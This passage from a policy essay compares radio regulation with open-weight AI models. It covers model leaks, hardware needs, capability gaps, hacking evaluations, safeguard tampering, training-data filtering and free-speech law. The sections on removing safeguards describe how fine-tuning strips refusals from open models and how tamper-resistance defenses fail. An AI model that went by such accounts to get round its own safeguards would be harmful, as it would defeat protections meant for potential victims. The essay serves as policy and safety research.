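In most of these cases the outcome depended on whether the activity involved something the state could detect or restrict. A transmitter could be located whenever it was used, an offshore station needed advertisers, and a telegraph company needed a partner overseas. Someone with a receiver needed nobody's help after buying or building it, so governments trying to control listening had to rely on informers, accidents or goodwill. Locating a transmitter was not always enough to shut it down. XERA's location was well known, but the station stayed on the air until Mexico had a reason to close it.

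Controls also lasted longer when people had an acceptable alternative. Shipowners could replace spark transmitters with better ones, British listeners who built their own sets could buy a license they considered fair, and Mexico got its own channels. Soviet listeners' only alternative to the jammed stations was their government's programs, so they kept searching for foreign broadcasts they could hear, and the government had to keep paying for the jammers.

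Three cases fit this pattern badly. British listeners were nearly impossible to detect, yet millions of them bought licenses. In 1917 most American amateurs obeyed the order to take down their receiving antennas as well as their transmitters, although the Navy had little chance of finding a hidden receiver. They accepted the order's purpose and expected it to end. The alternator, by contrast, was easy to control, but control of it soon lost its commercial value. Only General Electric made the machine, so the Navy could talk to the company directly, and the directors did as the officers asked. Within about five years short waves had made the alternator commercially obsolete, which neither the Navy nor General Electric had foreseen.

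## How far do open weights reach, and was it foreseen?

A published model can cross the world in minutes, so distance hardly limits its reach. Its reach depends on how capable the model is and how cheap a machine can run it. Specialists predicted much of how open weights have spread in this sense, but they were less successful at predicting which companies would publish the leading models and what people would do with them.

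### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply to use the weights for noncommercial work only, and Meta approved applications case by case. On March 3, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another as they download it, so there was no central copy to shut off.

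A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest model on a MacBook. Others soon had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer that cost less than $100. On March 13 a Stanford group described Alpaca, a version they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. In July Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a license that allowed most commercial uses.

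The leak was predictable, because Meta had handed out identical copies of a valuable file and any one recipient could give it away. The following two weeks were harder to predict, and they do resemble the amateurs' success in 1921. Meta had trained the largest model on about 2,000 data-center chips, but within days hobbyists found that they needed little equipment to run the smallest.

### What it takes to run a model

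To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The space they need is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Users can compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. Small groups of weights share a scale factor that sets the size of those values. The rounding usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

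The table compares a 30-billion-weight model with two large Chinese models from the summer of 2026. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from the developer's own description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and the figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
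| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 640 gigabytes | 160 gigabytes |
| A 30-billion-weight model | 30 billion | 60 gigabytes | 15 gigabytes |

The smallest of these fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need 18 of them to hold its weights alone. GLM-5.3, the better of the two at hacking, needs about a ninth as much memory as Kimi K3. Actual requirements are somewhat higher, because the scale factors and the text the model is processing also take up memory.

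Someone whose computer has too little memory to hold a big model can still run it slowly. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), though the set changes from token to token. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 52 gigabytes. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so a computer that fetched the weights from the drive would need about 7 seconds per token. A thousand-token answer would take two hours, which a patient user might accept. An automated hacking attempt that had to write a million tokens would take about 12 weeks.

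Developers can also move ability into smaller models through distillation. They have a large model write answers, often with its reasoning, and train a small model to reproduce them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most written by its larger models. One of the six has 32 billion weights and needs 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

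People can also rent the hardware or pay a hosting company by the token, and the price keeps falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

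### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open model 29 days later, on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka counts only models the public could use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

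Hacking ability matters more than general ability when a model might help criminals, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured it in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. In the second, each model attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours.

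GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI had not tried to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

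The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

Several other groups have measured the gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by their colleagues Lee and Barry (2026), used a version of the index built from hacking tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, compared GLM-5.2 with older American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separated benchmarks with public questions from those with secret questions.

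| Source | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average, as of October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | Best available | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | Best available | 8–10 months |
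| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some of the disagreement arises because the groups measured the gap up to different dates. AISI counted to the open model's release, and Lee and Barry counted to October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the later estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so the model was roughly five months behind at release. The later estimate is therefore not evidence that the gap has widened since July.

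The difference between public and private tests is harder to dismiss. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and if makers of open models do this more, public tests overstate how well their models perform compared with closed ones. Anyone relying on one of the smaller numbers should check whether the test's questions were secret.

Hacking ability doesn't follow general ability closely either. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind in general ability, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to attack 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code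 in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on about 20. It still did better than GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this unevenness to an American official's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The link is plausible, since distillation can pass on only what appears in the original model's outputs, and Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking ability than Z.ai did.

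### Who took up open models

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, under a license that let anyone use, change or resell it. A week later the company's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Other Chinese developers soon made most of the top-ranked open models. Many people fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models, which come in a wide range of sizes. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks.

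*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American developers' models accounted for about 16 percent. Downloads are a weak guide to use, because an automated testing system may fetch the same model every night, while a hosting company may fetch it once and serve a million people. Hugging Face also can't count copies that people pass on by other means.

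OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI* study found that open-weight models handled about a third of the text processed through it by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent over the year and came close to 30 percent in some weeks. These figures probably overstate open models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figures also exclude models that people run on their own machines.

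*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March 2026, though the two figures come from different months and leave out ChatGPT. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but R1 seems to have become famous well before open models could do much paid work.

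No measure covers people who run a model offline, just as the British Post Office could not count unlicensed listeners in 1923.

### What people do with them

About half of the open-model traffic in OpenRouter's study was role-play, in which users make up stories or talk with invented characters. Programming came second. Role-play hardly came up in the early arguments over open release, much as music for the home was hardly part of Marconi's plans for radio.

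The clearest early evidence of misuse concerned image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, judged almost 3,000 AI-generated pictures illegal, all posted on one dark-web forum in a single month. Offenders were running openly available models on their own computers, where no company could refuse or report their requests. In 2024 Reuters found that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although its license forbade military use.

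Hacking came later. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining software frameworks built for testing defenses, which let a model carry out an attack by itself, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers offer unauthorized access to closed models. The NCSC said that the frameworks are fast, thorough and cheap but exploit no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

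The NCSC's statement is good evidence that attackers use open weights, but much weaker evidence of marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do. That's because the agency didn't say how many attacks relied on open models and how many on resold access. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably turn to the resellers, where they would pay more and be more likely to lose access.

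The timing is also unclear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on November 3, reported that British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Either the evidence changed within three weeks, or attackers were using AI more without yet breaking into many more systems.

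Controlled tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the days after Mozilla publishes a fix for its Firefox browser but before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 read the published fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and wrote attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read the files on the victim's computer. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then make use of the stolen files.

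Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

### Which forecasts held up

Forecasts of the gap between open and closed models have been wrong in both directions. In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer argued that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI, yet the best models are still closed. In July 2026 Kimi K3 surprised people who had expected open models to be further behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. They had less reason for surprise than the headline suggests, because Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at four months in May 2026, and by Raschka's measure Kimi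 K3 was closer to the best closed models than R1 had been but not as close as Llama 3.1.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can grow if closed models improve faster. By October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was only 5 points below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because it was so good at hacking.

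One forecast about hacking was nearly right. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on June 4 that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. AISI warned that open models could soon match Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, but held back the weights for two weeks of security testing because of what the model could do, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, liken GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together.

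How Z.ai got there was harder to foresee. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had much of what Z.ai started from, though not its training data or methods. AISI's July tests were accurate about GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, but they could not show how much further training would improve its hacking ability. Similarly, the Austin-Cohen formula was reliable only for the kind of waves that the Navy had measured.

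Forecasts of who would lead were worse. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. Instead, Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Chinese companies took the lead among open models. Specialists already knew of DeepSeek, which had set off a price war in China in 2024, so its R1 model surprised them less than it surprised investors.

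Predictions of harm have often been too early or too dramatic. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) looks back at this and similar warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little had changed since GLM-5.3 reached the same level. By October 30, after a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

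The NCSC's account is closer to Lambert's description of a faster version of familiar trouble than to a disaster. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April. Anthropic had given selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If the weights had come out in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the defenders.

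## Where do model weights differ from radio signals?

Most lasting radio controls applied to transmitters, which neighbors could hear and inspectors could find and shut down. Whether similar controls could work on open-weight models depends partly on what one compares to a transmitter.

### What corresponds to what

Publishing model weights is a little like broadcasting. A developer puts a file on a public website, where anyone can download it without the developer knowing who they are. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which publish weights, are also as easy to identify as a station that announces its name. But a radio signal ends when the station stops sending, and a listener who records it has only that program. Someone who has a model's weights can keep using them to produce new text, software or images that the developer never saw.

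Weights are more like a free transmitter that anyone can copy than a signal. An open letter on Microsoft's website (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that people can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure, which is how people describe equipment. But weights do nothing without a computer, so the closest match to a transmitter is the weights and the computer together. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including computing power, training data, weights and people, and point out that different parties control them. A broadcaster in 1927 usually had the whole station in one place, and one license covered it.

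The person who downloads a model also resembles a radio listener. Both take something from a public source, need nobody's help afterward and are very hard to find. But a listener can only hear a program and repeat it, whereas someone with a capable model can use it to break into a hospital's network. The British Post Office could tolerate unlicensed listeners because each one cost it only ten shillings a year. A government worried about a dangerous model could not as easily tolerate missing a few of the people who had it.

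| Radio | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Weights plus a computer to run them | Copying the weights costs almost nothing |
| Signal | What the model produces | It may never leave the user's computer |
| Broadcasting station | A company that hosts a model for others | It answers each customer separately |
| Listener | Someone who runs a downloaded copy | The user can act on other people |

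Someone running a downloaded model is about as hard to find as a radio listener, but can affect other people as a transmitter operator can. Few radio controls had to deal with people who were both hard to find and able to affect others. The closest case is wartime spies, who sent short messages and moved around. Catching them took far more effort per station than licensing broadcasters did.

### Copies do not interfere

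In 1927, interference from 129 stations on the wrong frequencies was enough to ruin much of the broadcasting band, so almost everyone with a radio had a reason to want rules. Copies of a model's weights don't interfere with each other. If someone uses a copy of GLM-5.3 to attack a bank, their neighbor's copy works as well as before.

A regulator of model weights would therefore lack much of the help that the Federal Radio Commission got from the people it regulated. The commission knew which stations a change would hurt and could call on them to object. A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model doesn't know whom to call on. The people most likely to suffer are future victims of fraud or hacking, who don't yet know they will be victims. The model's users lose nothing when someone else misuses it, so they have little reason to watch each other.

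Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on open models, which compete with theirs for customers. Their support might help pass a law, but it would also open the law to Wheeler's complaint about radio licenses, that they came to protect the businesses that held them.

Open developers do share an interest in preventing careless releases. In an opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that a single misuse could end openness. If they are right, a careless release threatens every other open developer, somewhat as a badly tuned radio station threatened its neighbors. However, the whistle from a badly tuned station annoyed listeners the same evening. A disaster might come years after the careless developer had made its money, or never, so the shared interest is probably much weaker than it was among radio stations.

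### A model gives off no signal

A radio transmitter sends out a detectable signal whenever it is in use. In 1917 the Navy could locate one without knowing what its operator was saying or whether the messages did any harm. But a person can use a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection, without sending any signal for others to detect.

The computer does use electricity, and for the largest models it uses a lot. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 18 chips needed to hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight would draw up to

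18 × 700 = 12,600 watts

That is about as much as eight portable heaters use, not counting the rest of the equipment. That much power use would be noticeable in an apartment but not in an office building or a university. A model that fits on one gaming graphics card uses no more power than a video game does.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can centrally monitor the use of an open-weight model the way a developer can with a closed one. The 16 unsolved technical problems it lists include finding better ways to trace models and their use.

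Harmful uses of AI models often leave traces. A fraudulent email has to reach its victim, and a break-in may show up in a network's logs. Police can investigate these crimes whether or not the criminal used AI. But they usually start after someone has tried to do harm, and the evidence may not reveal which model was involved. Licensing let radio inspectors act earlier, because they could go after a station just for transmitting without permission.

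### Nobody can recall a copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button." OpenAI could stop offering the gpt-oss-120b file, but it could not take back the copies.

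The developer can't repair the copies either. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. This matters most when the correction removes an ability that some users want.

The Federal Radio Commission could soon correct a bad assignment because its licenses ran for only a few months. Released weights can't be recalled, so a regulator would have to decide before publication, when it knew least about how people would use the model. Developers can delay releasing the weights by first offering the model through a hosted service and watching how people use it, but they won't see what people could do by modifying the model.

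Taking down the main copy of a model still makes it harder to find, and casual users may not bother looking. Published models also become somewhat less important with age. An old model's hacking ability should become less dangerous as software makers repair the flaws it can find. Dangerous biological knowledge probably stays dangerous for longer, because the human immune system can't be patched like software.

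### Copying costs almost nothing

A second radio station like 1BCG would have taken nearly as much time and money to build as the first. The time needed to copy a model is just

time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 / connection speed in bits per second

At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 160 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 21 minutes. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, takes a little over three hours. The recipient then has a perfect copy and can pass it on.

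RCA tried to control radio receivers through the supply of vacuum tubes and failed, even though each tube had to come from a factory. By contrast, anyone who downloads a model can supply copies to others. A rule on copies would have to cover everyone who had one, while a rule on first publication would have to cover only the developer and anyone able to steal or leak the file.

Having a model's weights does not give someone everything the developer had. An earlier essay, *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), compares a trained model to a cake whose exact ingredients and recipe nobody can work out. Users can fine-tune the model, but without the training data they can't retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. The essay argues that an outsider could not have used the weights of Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

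This is still broadly true, but it matters less than it did in 2024. Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows that published weights can contain a good deal of what is needed to build a much more capable model, though it doesn't prove that outsiders could have done the same.

### Removing safeguards

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and to refuse dangerous requests. This later training leaves the knowledge in place and mostly affects when the model uses it, so further fine-tuning can undo the refusals without destroying the model's abilities. Developers may also provide separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but anyone running a private copy can leave them out.

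Many people want models without refusals, for reasons that range from writing fiction to committing crimes. Özcan and her coauthors report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests may miss the change.

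The most thorough comparison is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights and nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent. An automatic grader scored each altered model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Because an incoherent model is useless, results counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights suggested that greater size did not protect against tampering.

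Some of the 21 models had extra training to make them resist tampering. One method, TAR, simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make the tampering less effective. Another, CRL, disrupts the internal patterns that harmful requests produce. The table compares both with the ordinary version of the same model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | General ability before tampering | Highest harmfulness score after tampering |
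|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0.45 | 0.88 |
| With CRL | About 0.45 | 0.87 |
| With TAR | About 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL made almost no difference against the worst attack. TAR helped somewhat, but few users would accept its loss on the general test, where guessing would score about 0.1. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also trained defended versions of three models themselves, using seven methods. None of these versions withstood the full set of attacks without losing much of its usefulness. Against a much weaker attack, one carefully tuned defense cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore help against light or accidental damage to a model's safeguards, but it does not yet stop someone who is trying to remove them.

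Developers of these defenses have often reported much better results. They measure resistance in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. According to *TamperBench*'s summary of Casper and colleagues, papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred. This gap is a good reason to discount any defense that only its developers have tested.

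### Filtering the training data

If later training only hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from scientific papers related to biological weapons. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

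The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subjects and about as well on everything else. They still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other defenses had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly broke one of the other defenses, did not restore the knowledge.

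O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The fine-tuning attack that failed took only about 17 hours on two data-center chips. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the set they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions when given the relevant information, as a model that can search the web might be. Adding a second defense helped with that, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, and the models were small and not very capable.

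In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless document could stay in the training set without its dangerous sentences. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove the medicine while keeping the biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

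The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For filters that removed whole documents, the equivalent reduction in computing power was about 30-fold. Both kinds of filter worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging because larger models need safeguards most. But the 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned in its original training, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterward. The filtered model was about ten times as resistant to such teaching as a model whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

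Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in October and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse under different conditions. They also proved that a model's lack of dangerous information doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. Their experiments involved one filtered and one unfiltered model, with three runs in each condition, so they don't show that filtering never helps. But the results undermine the idea that a regulator could approve a model merely because its developer had filtered the data.

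Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, and it was ineffective against them in one test on gpt-oss. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out, because a model has to understand a security flaw to repair it. The clearest recent reports of criminals using open models concern hacking, so filtering, the most promising safeguard, is least likely to help with the misuse already reported.

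All these defenses are weaker than one would conclude from their numbers, because altered weights can be copied. Suppose that removing a safeguard took an expert six months and $200,000. That would stop nearly everyone, but one person who succeeded could publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. A safeguard on a published model therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result. A limit built into a radio transmitter did not have to be as strong, because each owner who wanted to defeat it had to alter their own transmitter.

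### Are weights speech?

American radio law justified licensing partly on the grounds that frequencies are scarce. Copies of a model are not scarce, so that argument does not apply to publishing weights. A government that required a license to publish weights would have to show either that weights are not speech or that its rule passes the tests courts apply to limits on speech.

The leading cases come from the fight over encryption in the 1990s. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) begins with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper about it. Bernstein sued and won, and a federal appeals court agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, because cryptographers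 use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was also speech. It then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding.

Other courts adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did and any effect on expression was incidental. A ruling that weights are speech would therefore not make every limit on publishing them unconstitutional.

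Rozenshtein argues that weights aren't speech at all, in roughly these steps:

1. Code counts as speech when people use it mainly to communicate ideas to one another.
2. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something.
3. Publishing weights is therefore not, in general, speech.

He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show that conveying information isn't enough to make something speech. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to give them one, but that does not make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that spreading weights is conduct.

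Civil-liberties groups and academics told the Commerce Department in 2024 that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

Rozenshtein's second step is the most open to dispute. Researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and a written description is no substitute. Rozenshtein replies that weights may be scientific data, but their main use is still to run a model. This is persuasive when a company releases a product to millions of people, but less so when a university publishes a small model so that others can check its findings. A law that treated the two alike would be easier to challenge.

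Users may have rights of their own. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that what a model writes is speech, even if no person wrote it. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He adds that most people don't need the weights, because they use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. But a hosting company needs the weights to offer an open model, so unless the developer supplied them privately, a ban on publication would also keep the company's customers from using the model.

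If courts did treat weights as speech, requiring a license to publish them could be a prior restraint, a rule that speakers must get official permission first. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and leave the final word to a prompt court ruling. Radio licensing put the burden on the stations, and in 1928, 32 of them lost their licenses because they had made no case for keeping them. Under the film rule, a regulator of weights would quickly need its own evidence that a model was dangerous.

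Courts demand less of a permit rule when it has nothing to do with what someone is saying, so the government would presumably argue that a limit on hacking ability concerns what a model does rather than what anyone says. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. This seems prudent because a system without them might collapse after a defeat in court, as Hoover's did in 1926.

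The First Amendment could matter when Americans download Chinese models, even though it doesn't restrict foreign governments or give Chinese developers a right to publish in China. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Whether that protection extends to a file of weights depends on the same unsettled question.

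### Developers, chips and hosting companies

Developers of leading AI models are as visible as broadcasting stations. Few organizations can afford to train such a model, and those that can need large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from a small number of suppliers. A government can find these developers and regulate them directly, as the US Navy could approach General Electric about the alternator. But the alternator had one maker in one country, while companies in China, the United States and France have all published model weights. One government's rules would leave suppliers elsewhere free to keep publishing.

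Most people who use open models depend on a hosting company such as Fireworks, an identifiable business with assets and customers to lose. Like the developer of a closed model, it can screen requests, keep records and stop offering a model. Use of published weights through these companies is therefore easier to control than use by people who run their own copies.

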